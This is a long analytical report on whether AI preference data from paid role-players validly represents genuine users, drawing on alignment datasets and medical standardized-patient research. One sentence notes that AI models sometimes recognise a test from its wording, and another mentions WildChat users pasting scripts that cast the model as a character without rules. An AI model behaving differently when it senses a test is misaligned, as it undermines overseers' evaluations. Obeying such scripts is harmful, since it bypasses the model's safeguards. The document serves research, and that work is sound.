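# Validity of preference data collected from role-played rather than genuine users

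## Who plays the user in alignment data

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI responses a person judged better, or how they rated a single response. The companies that make conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these records to train the systems to behave as people want, a goal the field calls alignment, and to test whether the training worked.

The judgments in alignment data often come from enacted users, who play a person with a need or situation that is not their own at that moment, usually for pay. A genuine user consults the system about a need of their own and will live with the result. Medical schools have long used enacted patients, known as standardized patients, to examine doctors, and have studied how well the method works. AI developers have studied enacted users much less. They need to know how far an enacted user's judgments can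 stand in for a genuine user's, especially in emotional support and safety, where a poor reply can do the most damage.

### From a choice to a trained model

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her mother died three weeks ago and that she cannot sleep. The chatbot produces two responses, one asking what her mother was like and the other suggesting ways to get through the night. She picks one. Her message, the two responses and her choice make up one item of preference data.

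*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human preferences to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, which yielded between 6 and 36 pairs of a better and a worse response. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives a response to a prompt a single score, higher for responses the contractors would have liked. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise that score, with a penalty for straying far from the version that had imitated the contractors. In this last step, the reward model's scores replace the judgments of the contractors, who may themselves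 have been standing in for users.

The link between choices and scores is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores counts. With equal scores the probability is one half. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Training runs the formula backwards: the developers know the choices, and they adjust the scores until those choices come out as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 people picked A, the scores settle about one point apart.

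The formula does not account for who made the choices. Suppose the 100 people were workers pretending to have lost a parent, and that people who were actually bereaved would have split 50 to 50 (the numbers are made up). The correct difference for bereaved users would then be zero, but the reward model has learned a difference of one point, and more data from the same workers would only reinforce the error.

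In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested their reward models on choices held back from training. For helpfulness, the predicted probabilities matched the crowdworkers' choices very well. The researchers concluded that people who use the trained system will prefer it at a predictable rate, adding in brackets "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Their conclusion depends on that condition, and testing the models on more choices by the same workers cannot check it.

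### Two gaps

Role-played users can differ from genuine ones in what they write to the system (the input gap) and in how they judge its responses. A worker asked to play someone recently bereaved may well open with the death and ask how to cope. A woman whose mother has just died may instead ask how to cancel a phone contract, and mention only in her fourth message that the phone was her mother's.

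The judgment gap is the difference between how enacted and genuine users rate the same response in the same conversation. For example, a worker playing a user and a woman who really can't sleep might send the same message about sleepless nights and receive the same two responses, A and B. The worker might pick A because it sounds caring, while the woman picks B because she is reading it at three in the morning. Both characters are invented, and real people might choose the other way round.

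Role-players can differ from genuine users in what they write and in how they judge the answers, and these two gaps are easily confused. If a researcher lets each group hold its own conversations and finds that genuine users give lower ratings, the cause may be the conversations, the judging or both. The gaps also need different remedies. Better scripts might narrow the first gap, but they don't help when a worker writes exactly what a bereaved person would write and then rates the answer as someone who isn't grieving.

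### How far the data stand from a genuine need

User turns in alignment data range from fully enacted to fully genuine. At the enacted end, a worker acts out an assigned scenario, such as a card that reads "your mother died three weeks ago". Requests that workers invent themselves are slightly closer to genuine use. Conversations in which workers discuss a past or present problem from their own lives, because a study asked for one, are closer still. At the genuine end, a woman whose mother has died writes because she cannot sleep, and rates the answer she receives.

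In one common arrangement, a contractor may read a real user's conversation weeks later and rate the responses on the user's behalf. The prompts are then fully genuine, but someone other than the user judges the responses. A single position on a scale from role-played to genuine can't describe this arrangement, so each dataset needs two positions, one for whoever wrote the prompt and one for whoever judged the response.

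In Anthropic's helpfulness data, the same person played the user and judged the responses. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers, people who take short paid tasks online, open a conversation with the model and ask for help, advice or the completion of a task. At each turn the worker saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. (In a separate collection, workers tried to elicit harmful responses and picked the more harmful one.) Bai and colleagues let workers choose the subject and told them to ask themselves whether a response was a reasonable attempt to help "me", adding that for a difficult personal situation, helping might involve empathy. A worker could therefore bring a real problem or make one up, and the data don't record which.

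Other features of the project also encouraged workers to invent requests. The researchers sent workers suggestions such as pasting in a web article for a summary, or asking the model whether it has a family. They generally discouraged repetition, and suspected that workers who had done the task many times drifted into "more esoteric interactions". At one stage about 20 workers supplied some 80% of the data. Twenty people do not have enough real problems of their own to fill tens of thousands of varied conversations, so most of the requests were probably invented.

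InstructGPT took its prompts mostly from contractors in the first training step and mostly from customers in the later two. People rarely sent instruction-like prompts to GPT-3 at the time, so Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors write the first ones. Some were arbitrary tasks, and others had to match uses that applicants had named on OpenAI's waiting list, which is close to an assigned scenario. Contractors wrote 89% of the 12,725 training prompts for the imitation step. Customers submitted 80% of the 33,207 training prompts for the reward model and all of the prompts for the reinforcement learning step.

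Contractors judged all of the responses, though, so they partly played the user even when a genuine user had written the prompt. The researchers asked them to infer what the user had wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and acknowledged that a contractor's reading might differ from the user's intention. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the guide told contractors to think about which output they would rather receive if they had the task themselves.

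The customers' prompts also did not always express a real need. They came from the Playground, a page where customers try out the models, and not from finished products. One of the schematic examples of customer prompts to GPT-3 is a script for the model to continue, in which a made-up human tells an AI assistant that he is feeling down. Only 3.9% of the test prompts asked for advice.

ESConv, a widely used collection of emotional support conversations, comes closer to the case of the bereaved woman. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, paired crowdworkers in text chats, one as help-seeker and one as trained supporter. ESConv therefore records human support, not AI responses, but researchers train and test AI systems on it. Before each chat, the seeker picked a problem and an emotion from short lists, rated the emotion's intensity from 1 to 5, described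 the situation, and said whether it was current or from earlier in life. In 75.2% of conversations, the seeker reported a current experience. During the chat, the seeker rated helpfulness after every two messages from the supporter, and the average rating rose from 4.03 out of 5 in the first phase to 4.44 in the last.

Later papers describe ESConv in two different ways. *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), a review of support systems, describes crowdworkers "acting as" supporters and help-seekers, which a reader could easily take to mean role-play. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) uses ESConv as its public reference dataset for authentic support conversations, but cautions that the supporters were trained peers, not professional counsellors. The survey figure supports the second description. Still, seekers took part because a task was open, nobody checked their answers, and the researchers'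 criteria for a high-quality conversation included a drop of at least one point in reported distress. That criterion skews the dataset towards people whom the chat had helped, or who reported that it had.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected ratings of AI responses from a much broader group. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to them or their values, and two on something controversial where they live. The participant wrote the opening message, rated up to four responses from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. Participants wrote as themselves and rated the responses to their own messages, on subjects including health, job search and relationships.

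Participants have six conversations to complete, and they lack the kind of unchosen occasion that leads a bereaved woman to start one. Kirk and colleagues also found that the type of conversation significantly changed which topics people raised, so the instruction shaped the input. They capped responses at 50 words to keep length from swaying the ratings, which leaves little room for the kind of answer a grieving person might want.

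The user turns in *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) come from people who were using ChatGPT for their own purposes. They received free access in exchange for consent to publish their conversations, and the dataset contains just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. The conversations have no ratings, so WildChat by itself is not preference data.

These users are also an unusual sample. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that they are anonymous, that heavy users dominate, and that a free service without a login may attract people who want explicit or prohibited content. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid a large amount of non-conversational activity. Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of English conversations and found that 62% of opening prompts asked for help with writing, mostly creative. Genuine users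 can also role-play, as some did by pasting in scripts from social media that cast the model as a character without rules.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, tried to extract the missing judgments from users' conversations. They had GPT-4 look for signs of satisfaction ("thank you") or dissatisfaction ("revise it") in users' next messages, and found some in about 12.8% of nearly 149,000 multi-turn conversations. In the main version of the dataset, the response that drew a complaint was paired with a preferred response, which GPT-4 wrote from its summary of what the user seemed to want. The complaint came from a genuine user, but that user never saw the response recorded as preferred.

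| Source | Who wrote the user's turns | Who judged the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness data | Crowdworkers, own choice of request | The same crowdworkers, at each turn |
| Ouyang and colleagues, reward model data | Customers (80%), contractors (20%) | Contractors |
| Liu and colleagues, ESConv | Crowdworkers with a current or past problem | The same crowdworkers, during and after the chat |
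| Kirk and colleagues, PRISM | Paid participants, as themselves | The same participants, at each turn |
| Zhao and colleagues, WildChat | Genuine users | Nobody |
| Shi and colleagues, WildFeedback | Genuine users | Genuine users' complaints, as GPT-4 read them |

In these alignment datasets, the person who needs a response is often not the person who judges it. This is a better criticism than the common one that the data is role-played, because none of the datasets consists mainly of people playing an assigned character, and two of them start from the words of genuine users. InstructGPT is the clearest case. Its reward model learned mostly from customers' prompts, but entirely from contractors' judgments of the responses. A critic who objects only to invented prompts would have just a mild reservation about that dataset and would overlook the fact that contractors, not customers, judged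 the responses.

### What the laboratories now disclose

These datasets date from 2021 to 2024, and the leading companies no longer publish their collection methods in comparable detail. European Union law requires some of what they do publish. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a summary of its training content using a common template.

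OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it may train on people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs. It also lists synthetic data from its own earlier models and data created by its staff and vendors, including work by experienced professionals meant to represent real office tasks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists human-preference data, users' chats with the Gemini apps, synthetic data and data from Google's own workforce. A Gemini help page (Google, 2026) adds that human reviewers, some from outside service providers, look at part of what users write. If those reviewers rate responses, then users write the prompts and other people judge the answers, as with InstructGPT.

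Anthropic can now train on more of its users' conversations. Its older *model training notice* covered conversations that users had submitted as feedback or opted to share, along with those flagged for breaking its rules. Wheeler (2025) reported in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that from 25 September 2025 the company may train on consumer conversations unless the user switches this off. Anthropic also still uses crowdworkers. Its privacy policy names data from "our users or crowd workers", according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, and the document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 has a section on crowd workers. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that every developer whose policies it examined trains on chats by default.

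Data for emotional support may be different. Inflection AI aims to build models with emotional intelligence, and its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes its proprietary data as a mix of commissioned and synthetic datasets. The term "commissioned" alone does not show whether contributors worked from a script, a recalled problem, or something in between.

None of this shows who judged the responses. A user's chat can enter training as text to imitate, as a prompt for a contractor to rate responses to, or with the user's own thumbs-up attached. Only the last records the user's own judgment. Neither OpenAI nor Google says what share of preference judgments came from users rating responses to their own requests. Outside observers find the disclosures thin in general. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, counted 39 summaries and 20 still missing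 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Developers responded to a similar law in California with broad descriptions that lacked details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The safest reading is that large developers now mix role-played and genuine sources, in proportions that outsiders do not know.

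### Why anyone uses enacted users

Most developers would presumably prefer to collect data from genuine users, but the most obvious obstacle is privacy. People in distress tell chatbots things they would not want a contractor to read, and records from crisis lines are mostly closed to researchers for that reason. Conversations in which workers role-play grief can be published without exposing anyone.

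Cost is another reason to use paid workers, who will compare two responses at every turn for hours, under instructions the developer can revise. Most genuine users leave without giving feedback. In WildChat, about 87% of multi-turn conversations contained no usable sign of approval or complaint. Paying workers per task does introduce a distortion, however, because it gives them an incentive to keep conversations quick, as Bai and colleagues noted.

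Rare cases may be the strongest reason to have workers play the user. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark responses that gave harmful advice or failed to discourage self-harm, among other faults, but most of these faults were too rare in customers' traffic for a statistically significant comparison between models. A developer who wants a thousand conversations about suicide cannot wait for real users to start them, and has good reason not to want those users talking to an untested model. Somebody has to read both responses to compare them, including the bad one, and it is better that this person be a worker who knows what the task is and can stop. For the same reasons of cost and safety, some developers have a language model play the user instead, which raises further problems.

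### Reliability and validity

Whether role-played feedback is good enough depends on its reliability and its validity, which people often confuse. Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, for instance when a second worker judges the same pair of responses. Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular use of the measurement, here as a stand-in for genuine users' judgments. If a hundred workers play a bereaved woman and all pick response A, their judgments are reliable, but those judgments are not a valid stand-in if bereaved people prefer B. Validity also varies with the use, so the same workers' ratings may be good evidence of whether a response kept to the requested length but poor evidence of whether it would comfort anyone.

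Developers mostly report reliability. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choices between two options. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their results held for contractors who had produced no training data. These new contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for those inside it. But the new contractors came from the same vendors and judged the same customers' prompts as outsiders, so the test shows that one contractor can replace another without establishing whether either can replace the customer.

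Bai and colleagues found lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who often wrote about difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, which the researchers attributed to the choice between two responses being harder on those topics. They therefore did not select workers for agreement. Doing so would have raised the reliability of the data by removing people who brought up hard subjects, presumably including grief.

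## What standardized patients measure well

The most reassuring results on standardized patients concern which questions doctors ask, which tests they order, and which drugs they prescribe. Medical records leave out some of this information, and a doctor with poor results may simply have sicker patients. Standardized patients bring every doctor the same illness, and because the researchers know what that illness is, they can also check whether the doctor managed it correctly.

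### From script to checklist

Each case begins as a script. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, a study of Dutch out-of-hours medical centres, trained callers worked from a sheet giving the patient's personal details, clinical problem, state of mind (such as feeling anxious) and answers to the questions staff should ask. A separate panel of general practitioners read the cases and judged them realistic.

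*Simulated patients and their reality* (Das, Daniels and colleagues, 2022) describes how small choices of wording mattered in scripts for tuberculosis in urban India. Asthma patients in the communities where the team worked often say that the top breath stays stuck at the top and the bottom one at the bottom, while tuberculosis patients say that they get breathless. The team taught its standardized patients to avoid the asthma phrase because it could have sent a doctor towards the wrong diagnosis. The people playing the patients also helped work out their characters' names, castes and likely jobs, in case a doctor asked.

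Standardized patients are trained in recall as well as acting. In *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice*, Luck and Peabody (2002) trained 45 professional actors for eight cases, about six actors to a case. Over five sessions, the actors learned to play the patient and to observe and recall what the doctor did. For *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient*, researchers chose people who could memorize a script and take direction, then rehearsed posture, facial expression and emotional responses with them.

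Researchers then need to check the portrayal. For *Clinicians' tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults*, one experienced actor played the same patient for every trainee doctor, after a pilot consultation with a research assistant. In their review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, Hrisos, Eccles and colleagues (2009) looked for several safeguards: whether the case matched how the illness really presents, whether outsiders found it believable, how the actors had trained, and whether anyone had detected them. Some studies lacked adequate checks. Luck and Peabody did not measure whether an actor's performance changed from one visit to the next, but believed it had not, based on anecdotes and results from medical schools.

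In a medical school examination, the student meets the actor in a designated room, usually under observation, and knows it is a test. An unannounced standardized patient arrives among the day's ordinary patients, without the doctor knowing that the visit is a test. In *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, researchers in urban China sent four to each health centre, two portraying angina and two portraying asthma. They saw whichever doctor an ordinary patient would have seen, wore a concealed recorder, paid the fees, bought every drug prescribed, and answered a survey on the way out.

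Doctors know they are being assessed in the examination, so it measures what they can do, while the unannounced visit measures what they do on a working day. In *Using Standardized Patients to Measure Quality*, Glassman, Luck and colleagues (2000) warned that standardized patients' success with students might not carry over to judging the care that practising doctors provide. Das and colleagues cite Rethans and colleagues (1991), who compared general practitioners' performance in an examination with their actual practice, as part of the evidence that knowledge and practice differ systematically.

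After the visit, Luck and Peabody's actors filled in a checklist, marking 35 to 45 items as done or not done. For a patient with chronic lung disease, the items included asking about smoking, listening to the lungs and checking that the patient used an inhaler properly. An expert panel had drawn the items from national guidelines. Luck and Peabody did not have the actors rate the doctor overall because they thought such ratings were more subjective and less consistent between raters. The last step is a detection survey, in which the researchers ask the doctors whether they noticed an actor.

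### Who notices the actor

Das and colleagues report that when researchers went back to providers and asked whether they had recognized any standardized patients, fewer than 5% had. Other studies have done much worse. Cox and Fritz (2022), in *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, describe one in which 40% of primary care physicians could identify the two actors who had visited them, although they rated the actors as very realistic. In Luck and Peabody's Californian clinics, doctors reported detecting the actor in 27 of the 40 visits that yielded a usable recording, by the paper's own count. (Its discussion section mentions only "some" detections.)

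Luck and Peabody attribute the detections to consent, since their doctors had agreed in advance to see standardized patients and knew that some would come. The detection rate of under 5% can therefore vary between studies, so each new study has to survey its own doctors.

Detection rates also leave out how often doctors mistake real patients for actors. Researchers need that figure to tell whether doctors can distinguish the two, because a doctor who suspects everybody will detect every actor. Doctors who suspect nobody will detect none, even if the acting is bad.

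In *Comparison of real and standardized patients in Degree in Medicine*, Díez, Franchez and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned medical students at the University of Navarra in Spain to a consultation with a real patient or a standardized one (an actor), and 107 took part. Afterwards the students guessed which kind of patient they had seen. Of those with a real patient, 72.2% were right, against 28.3% of those with an actor. The difference is highly significant, but it arises because most students in both groups guessed "real", 72.2% in the first and 71.7% in the second. Their guesses therefore carried practically no information about which kind of patient they had seen.

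A physician with expertise in medical simulation, who watched the recordings without being told which patients were actors, guessed correctly for all three year groups. In a German pilot study, *Can Psychotherapy Trainees Distinguish Standardized Patients From Real Patients?*, 28 trainees gave real and standardized patients similar scores for authenticity. But the trainees were watching six recorded extracts, so they could not test the patients with questions the script didn't cover.

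### How accurate the reports are

Luck and Peabody tested whether actors report a visit accurately. The actors carried hidden recorders, and a trained medical-records abstractor scored the transcripts using the same checklist as the actors. The actors' and abstractor's scores agreed on 91% of 1,258 items. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81. Agreement ranged from 88% for depression to 95% for diabetes.

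The actors marked 95% of the things the recording showed the doctor had done, and correctly left unmarked 85% of the things the doctor had not done. Most of the errors therefore favoured the doctor, as expected, since the actors had been told to give the benefit of the doubt. If a doctor did 24 of 40 things, the actor would credit about 23 of the 24 and wrongly add two or so of the other 16. The total would be about 25, close to the true count despite several wrong marks. The check left out another 287 items from the physical examination because an audio recording cannot show, for example, whether a doctor looked at a patient's ankles.

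Actors' reports have also been used as the standard for judging cheaper methods. In *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction*, Peabody and colleagues (2000) sent unannounced standardized patients with eight cases to 20 doctors at two Veterans Affairs medical centres. They scored the care against the same criteria using the actors' reports, the doctors' responses to vignettes describing the same cases, and the doctors' records of the visits. The average scores were 76.2%, 71.0% and 65.6%, respectively. A larger study at four sites, announced by UCSF (2004), found similar scores of 73%, 68% and 63%.

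The ten-point gap between reports and records suggests that doctors do much that they never write down. Generous scoring by the actors explains little of this gap. If the relation Luck and Peabody found between actors' scores and recordings held here, an actor's score of 76% would correspond to about 74% on a recording.

Peabody and colleagues treated the standardized patients as the gold standard, so their trial tested vignettes and records but could not have exposed a fault in the standardized patients. If the doctors had spotted the actors and tried harder, the actors would have reported the extra effort accurately, and the comparison would not have shown that real patients got less. Comparing averages is also a weak test, as Hrisos and colleagues point out, because two methods can produce similar averages while disagreeing about nearly every doctor. Only four of the 15 reports in their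 review used appropriate statistics.

### Whether clinicians act the same with real patients

A doctor who cannot tell an actor from a patient has no reason to treat the two differently, except in response to what they say and do. The low detection rates are therefore indirect evidence that clinicians behave normally on unannounced visits. This evidence does not apply to announced visits, where the clinician knows the patient is an actor.

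Bard, Forsberg and colleagues (2023) compared 36 Swedish cattle vets' motivational interviewing skills with actors and with real clients in *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in 'simulated' and 'real-life' consultations differ*. In motivational interviewing, an adviser draws out a client's own reasons for changing something instead of issuing instructions. Each vet was due to hold three telephone consultations with actors playing farm staff and to record five consultations with real clients. Coders who knew neither the vets nor the clients scored the recordings from 1 to 5.

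The vets' average score for empathy was 2.95 with actors but 2.27 with real clients, and their score for partnership, or treating the client as an equal, was 3.12 with actors but 2.05 with real clients. They sought the client's collaboration about 2.8 times per 20 minutes with actors and 0.6 times with real clients. But with real clients they gave more praise and more often reflected back what the client had said.

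The study found a difference, but it cannot show that the acting caused it, because the role-plays and real consultations also differed in other ways. The actors spoke by telephone and the clients in person. Each role-play had one topic, while a real visit might cover several amid other farm activity. The vets already had working relationships with their clients. Vet and client were also of the same sex in 81% of the role-plays but only 44% of the real consultations, and Bard and colleagues cite research that links such matches to more equal conversation.

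The vets' order changed less between actors and real clients than their scores did. Bard and colleagues sorted 36 vets into four groups by training and skill, and only five changed group between the two settings, all of them trained vets. The 18 vets who had not yet been trained were in the lowest group both times, so the meaningful agreement was 13 out of the 18 trained vets. The researchers had also set lower thresholds for real consultations to spread the vets out. Still, the vets who did best with actors had real clients who spoke in favour of change about one and a half times as often as the clients of untrained vets. Grouping the vets by their real consultations gave much the same ratio.

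Studies of human health care found a weaker link between clinicians' scores with actors and their scores with real clients. *Correspondence of Motivational Interviewing Adherence and Competence Ratings* (Decker, Carroll and colleagues, 2012) compared clinicians' sessions with real and role-played clients. According to Bard and colleagues, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. They also report that Imel and colleagues (2014) found an average correlation of 0.4 for therapists' adherence to motivational interviewing, with a range from 0.04 to 0.75. A correlation of 0.4 means that scores with actors account for about 16% of the variation in scores with clients.

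Hrisos and colleagues explain that correlations shrink when all the clinicians are about equally good, and that they don't detect a constant shift. If every therapist scored exactly one point lower with real clients than with actors, the correlation would be perfect. A developer who only wants to know which of two systems is better might accept a constant shift. Low correlations are more worrying, because they suggest that the better performer with actors may not be the better one with clients.

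The Navarra trial is weaker evidence on this question than its randomized design suggests. Díez and colleagues found no significant differences in perceptions or knowledge test scores between students who saw real patients and those who saw standardized ones, but they did not measure how the students treated the patients. Only one student in each workshop of about ten entered the consulting room while the others watched on a monitor, so about a dozen students met a patient face to face. Each year group had one real and one standardized patient, six people in all, which makes it hard to separate the effect of acting from differences between those individuals. Because the students did not know which kind of patient they had, the trial could not show how knowing would affect their conduct.

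In the focus groups, students compared real and simulated patients. One said that a real patient makes you take more care over the little details. Another thought it easier to ask a simulated patient about the risk of suicide. A third said that if an actor mentioned a son's death in a traffic accident, they would steer the conversation back to the patient's foot, but that they couldn't do this with a real patient. These are opinions about how they would behave rather than observations of their behavior. They also conflict with the behavior of the Swedish vets, who showed more empathy with actors. Perhaps people under assessment display empathy because they expect credit for it, while real grief makes them more careful in ways that a checklist would miss. Whatever the explanation, there is no obvious way to adjust results from an announced simulation to predict conduct with real patients.

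### What follows if a patient acts in a given way

Most of this research assumes that a standardized patient should resemble a real one as closely as possible. Das and colleagues reject that aim and defend the method on other grounds. Their argument has four steps:

1. The provider is real, and believes that the patient is real.
2. The researchers decide what the patient says and does, and know which illness the patient is supposed to have.
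3. If a change in the script brings a change in care, the visits therefore show how providers respond to that behaviour by a patient.
4. Since the researchers chose the behaviour, the visits provide no evidence of how often real patients behave that way.

The first premise is well supported where fewer than 5% of providers in the detection survey notice the standardized patient, and doubtful where 40% do. The third requires enough visits to separate the effect of the script from ordinary variation between providers. The fourth follows from the second, and better acting cannot change that. Das and colleagues ask what "realistic" would mean, given how much real patients differ.

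Das and colleagues see control over the patient's behaviour as the method's main strength. In their tuberculosis research, doctors often failed to hand out a free voucher for tests, so the team had standardized patients ask for it to find out whether asking helped. If it did, posters could tell real patients to ask, so it would not matter that few currently do. Das and colleagues compare this with an experiment in Kenya, where researchers put up posters in public transport vans urging passengers to speak up about reckless driving. Passengers had seldom objected before, but they did once the posters were up, and accidents and deaths fell.

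The method's limits showed when the team tried to make it more realistic. Standardized patients normally visit once, but doctors often tell patients to come back if they do not improve, and might reach the right diagnosis on a later visit. In January 2018, Das and colleagues sent standardized patients with a cough and fever to 16 providers in Delhi, eight with degrees in biomedicine and eight trained in Ayurveda or other alternative systems. The patients returned whenever the provider asked them to, pretended to have taken their medicine, and reported no improvement.

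No provider became suspicious, but some did not remember a patient they had seen two or three days earlier. Most asked few questions and dispensed more medicine. The team had not planned for this and had to decide what a patient in that position would do. It decided that on the third visit the patient would say the medicines were not helping and ask whether there was anything to worry about. Eleven providers were asked this. Nine gave another diagnosis, such as a sore throat, and two ordered a chest X-ray and then diagnosed tuberculosis. Of the providers who had not mentioned an X-ray at the first visit, only two moved towards one without such a prompt.

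Das and colleagues conclude that single visits do not usually misrepresent the direction of a provider's care, as long as the patient complies and does not push. The pilot had only 16 providers and no comparison group that returned without asking the question, so it cannot establish that the question caused the two X-rays. It does show how soon a fixed script becomes inadequate. All 16 series of visits began with the same sentence, but no two took the same course, so the team had to write new instructions after every visit. The researchers also had to decide for themselves how long a patient would put up with a useless treatment, and they assumed the patient would always come back. Real patients may go to another doctor, and in Mumbai some who were given a free X-ray voucher waited up to six months to use it.

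### From doctors to AI systems

The same reasoning applies when an AI system takes the doctor's place. Suppose a worker sends a chatbot a message from a bereaved woman who has started drinking in order to sleep, and a reader checks whether the response addresses the drinking. This test shows what the system does when a user writes that message. But a worker who provides preference data by choosing between two responses is making the woman's decision for her, and Das and colleagues say the method "collapses" when it comes to a patient's decision. Role-play is therefore better supported as a way to test the system's behavior than as a way to learn the user's preferences.

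Standardized patients may work even better as a probe of chatbots than of doctors. A doctor can notice that an actor looks healthy, but a text chatbot has only the text and whatever the product has stored about the account. If a worker copies a genuine user's message word for word into the same context, the system cannot tell the two apart. A developer can also send the message a hundred times and change a single phrase, which would not work on a doctor who remembered the earlier visits. AI models do sometimes recognize a test from its wording or setting, however, and the premise that they can't tell it from genuine use then fails, just as it does when a doctor spots the actor.

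The analogy is weaker where workers invent the message. A probe gives the quality of the response to a particular input, but a system's overall quality also depends on how often users send that input:

overall quality = sum over all inputs x of p(x) × q(x)

Enacted users can help to measure q(x), the chance of a good response to input x, but only genuine users can reveal p(x), the share of them who write x. In an invented example, system A responds well to 90% of messages that open by mentioning a death and to 40% of those in which a bereaved person asks about cancelling a phone contract. System B manages 70% and 60%. If four in five enacted users open with the death, A wins by 80% to 68%. If only one in five genuine users does so, B wins by 62% to 50%. The comparison based on enacted users would then rank the systems wrongly, even if each response rate was measured accurately.

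Longer conversations raise the problem that Das and colleagues encountered on their second and third visits. Once the chatbot has replied, the worker must decide whether the woman argues, changes the subject or leaves. Each decision adds an assumption about users, so a probe is most valid for the chatbot's first response and becomes less valid with each later turn.

Medicine also has a standard of good care that does not depend on the patient's opinion. A patient with signs of tuberculosis needs a test for it, whether or not the patient wants one. Some AI responses can be checked in a similar way, for example for whether they give the right emergency number. National guidelines have no equivalent standard for comforting a grieving person, and much of what makes comfort good is how that person takes it. A developer can list items such as "acknowledges the loss", but choosing them already requires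 a view of what bereaved people value. This seriously limits the use of role-played users to evaluate emotional support, because they may accurately measure how the system behaves without showing whether that behavior is good.

The medical results do not automatically apply to people who play users for AI companies. Luck and Peabody's actors had five training sessions, a fixed case and a checklist of things that either happened or did not. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had their own subjects and opinions, so they were not standardized patients in any useful sense. The 91% agreement between actors and recordings is therefore no evidence that the crowdworkers' choices were accurate.

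Das and colleagues argue that the method's success in measuring doctors is not a reason to trust enacted preferences. But they don't show that those preferences are wrong, or give any reason to expect a worker's choice to differ from the bereaved woman's. The two might agree most of the time. To find out, researchers would need both kinds of people to rate the same clinicians or the same responses.

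## How standardized and real patients rate the same doctors

*Ratings of Physician Communication by Real and Standardized Patients* (Fiscella, Franks and colleagues, 2007) compared actors' and real patients' ratings of the same doctors on the same questionnaire. This is medicine's closest parallel to preference data, because the actors gave their own impression of how a doctor had treated them, much as a crowdworker judges a chatbot's response.

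The team recruited 100 primary care doctors around Rochester, New York, who agreed to receive two unannounced standardized patients over the next year. In one visit, the actor described ordinary heartburn and showed little distress. In the other, the actor described vague chest pain and several unexplained symptoms, and showed moderate distress. Five actors made all the visits and filled in the questionnaire after each visit. Research assistants also approached about 50 consecutive patients in each doctor's waiting room, and 96% of them completed the questionnaire. The team had both kinds of rating for 96 doctors.

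The questionnaire measures how far the doctor supports the patient's autonomy, meaning the patient's own part in decisions. Its five statements include that the doctor encouraged questions and that the doctor tried to understand the patient's view before suggesting a change. Raters give their impressions, rather than a record of what the doctor did, by marking each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals run from 5 to 25.

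### Different scores and a different order

| | Standardized patients | Real patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per doctor | 2 | about 49 |
| Mean score (5 to 25) | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Share of variance due to the doctor | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Reliability of a doctor's average | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Real patients scored the doctors almost five points higher than the actors did. A constant difference would matter little for preference data, because it would not change how the doctors rank.

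But standardized and real patients ranked the doctors quite differently. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores, was 0.28. Fiscella and colleagues point out that if an insurer paid bonuses for good communication, different doctors would get them depending on who did the rating.

The actors were also much more consistent. Differences between doctors, rather than between raters or visits, accounted for 40% of the variance in the actors' ratings but only 7% in the real patients' ratings. This share equals the expected correlation between two raters of the same kind who see the same doctor, so agreement was moderate among actors (0.40) and very low among real patients (0.07).

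### Correcting for unreliability

A low correlation can come from noise. Two visits are a small sample of a doctor's behaviour, and if one of them fell on a bad morning, the actors' average would be wrong even if actors and patients had the same standards. Fiscella and colleagues therefore estimated how high the correlation could have been, using the Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of an average of n ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

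reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

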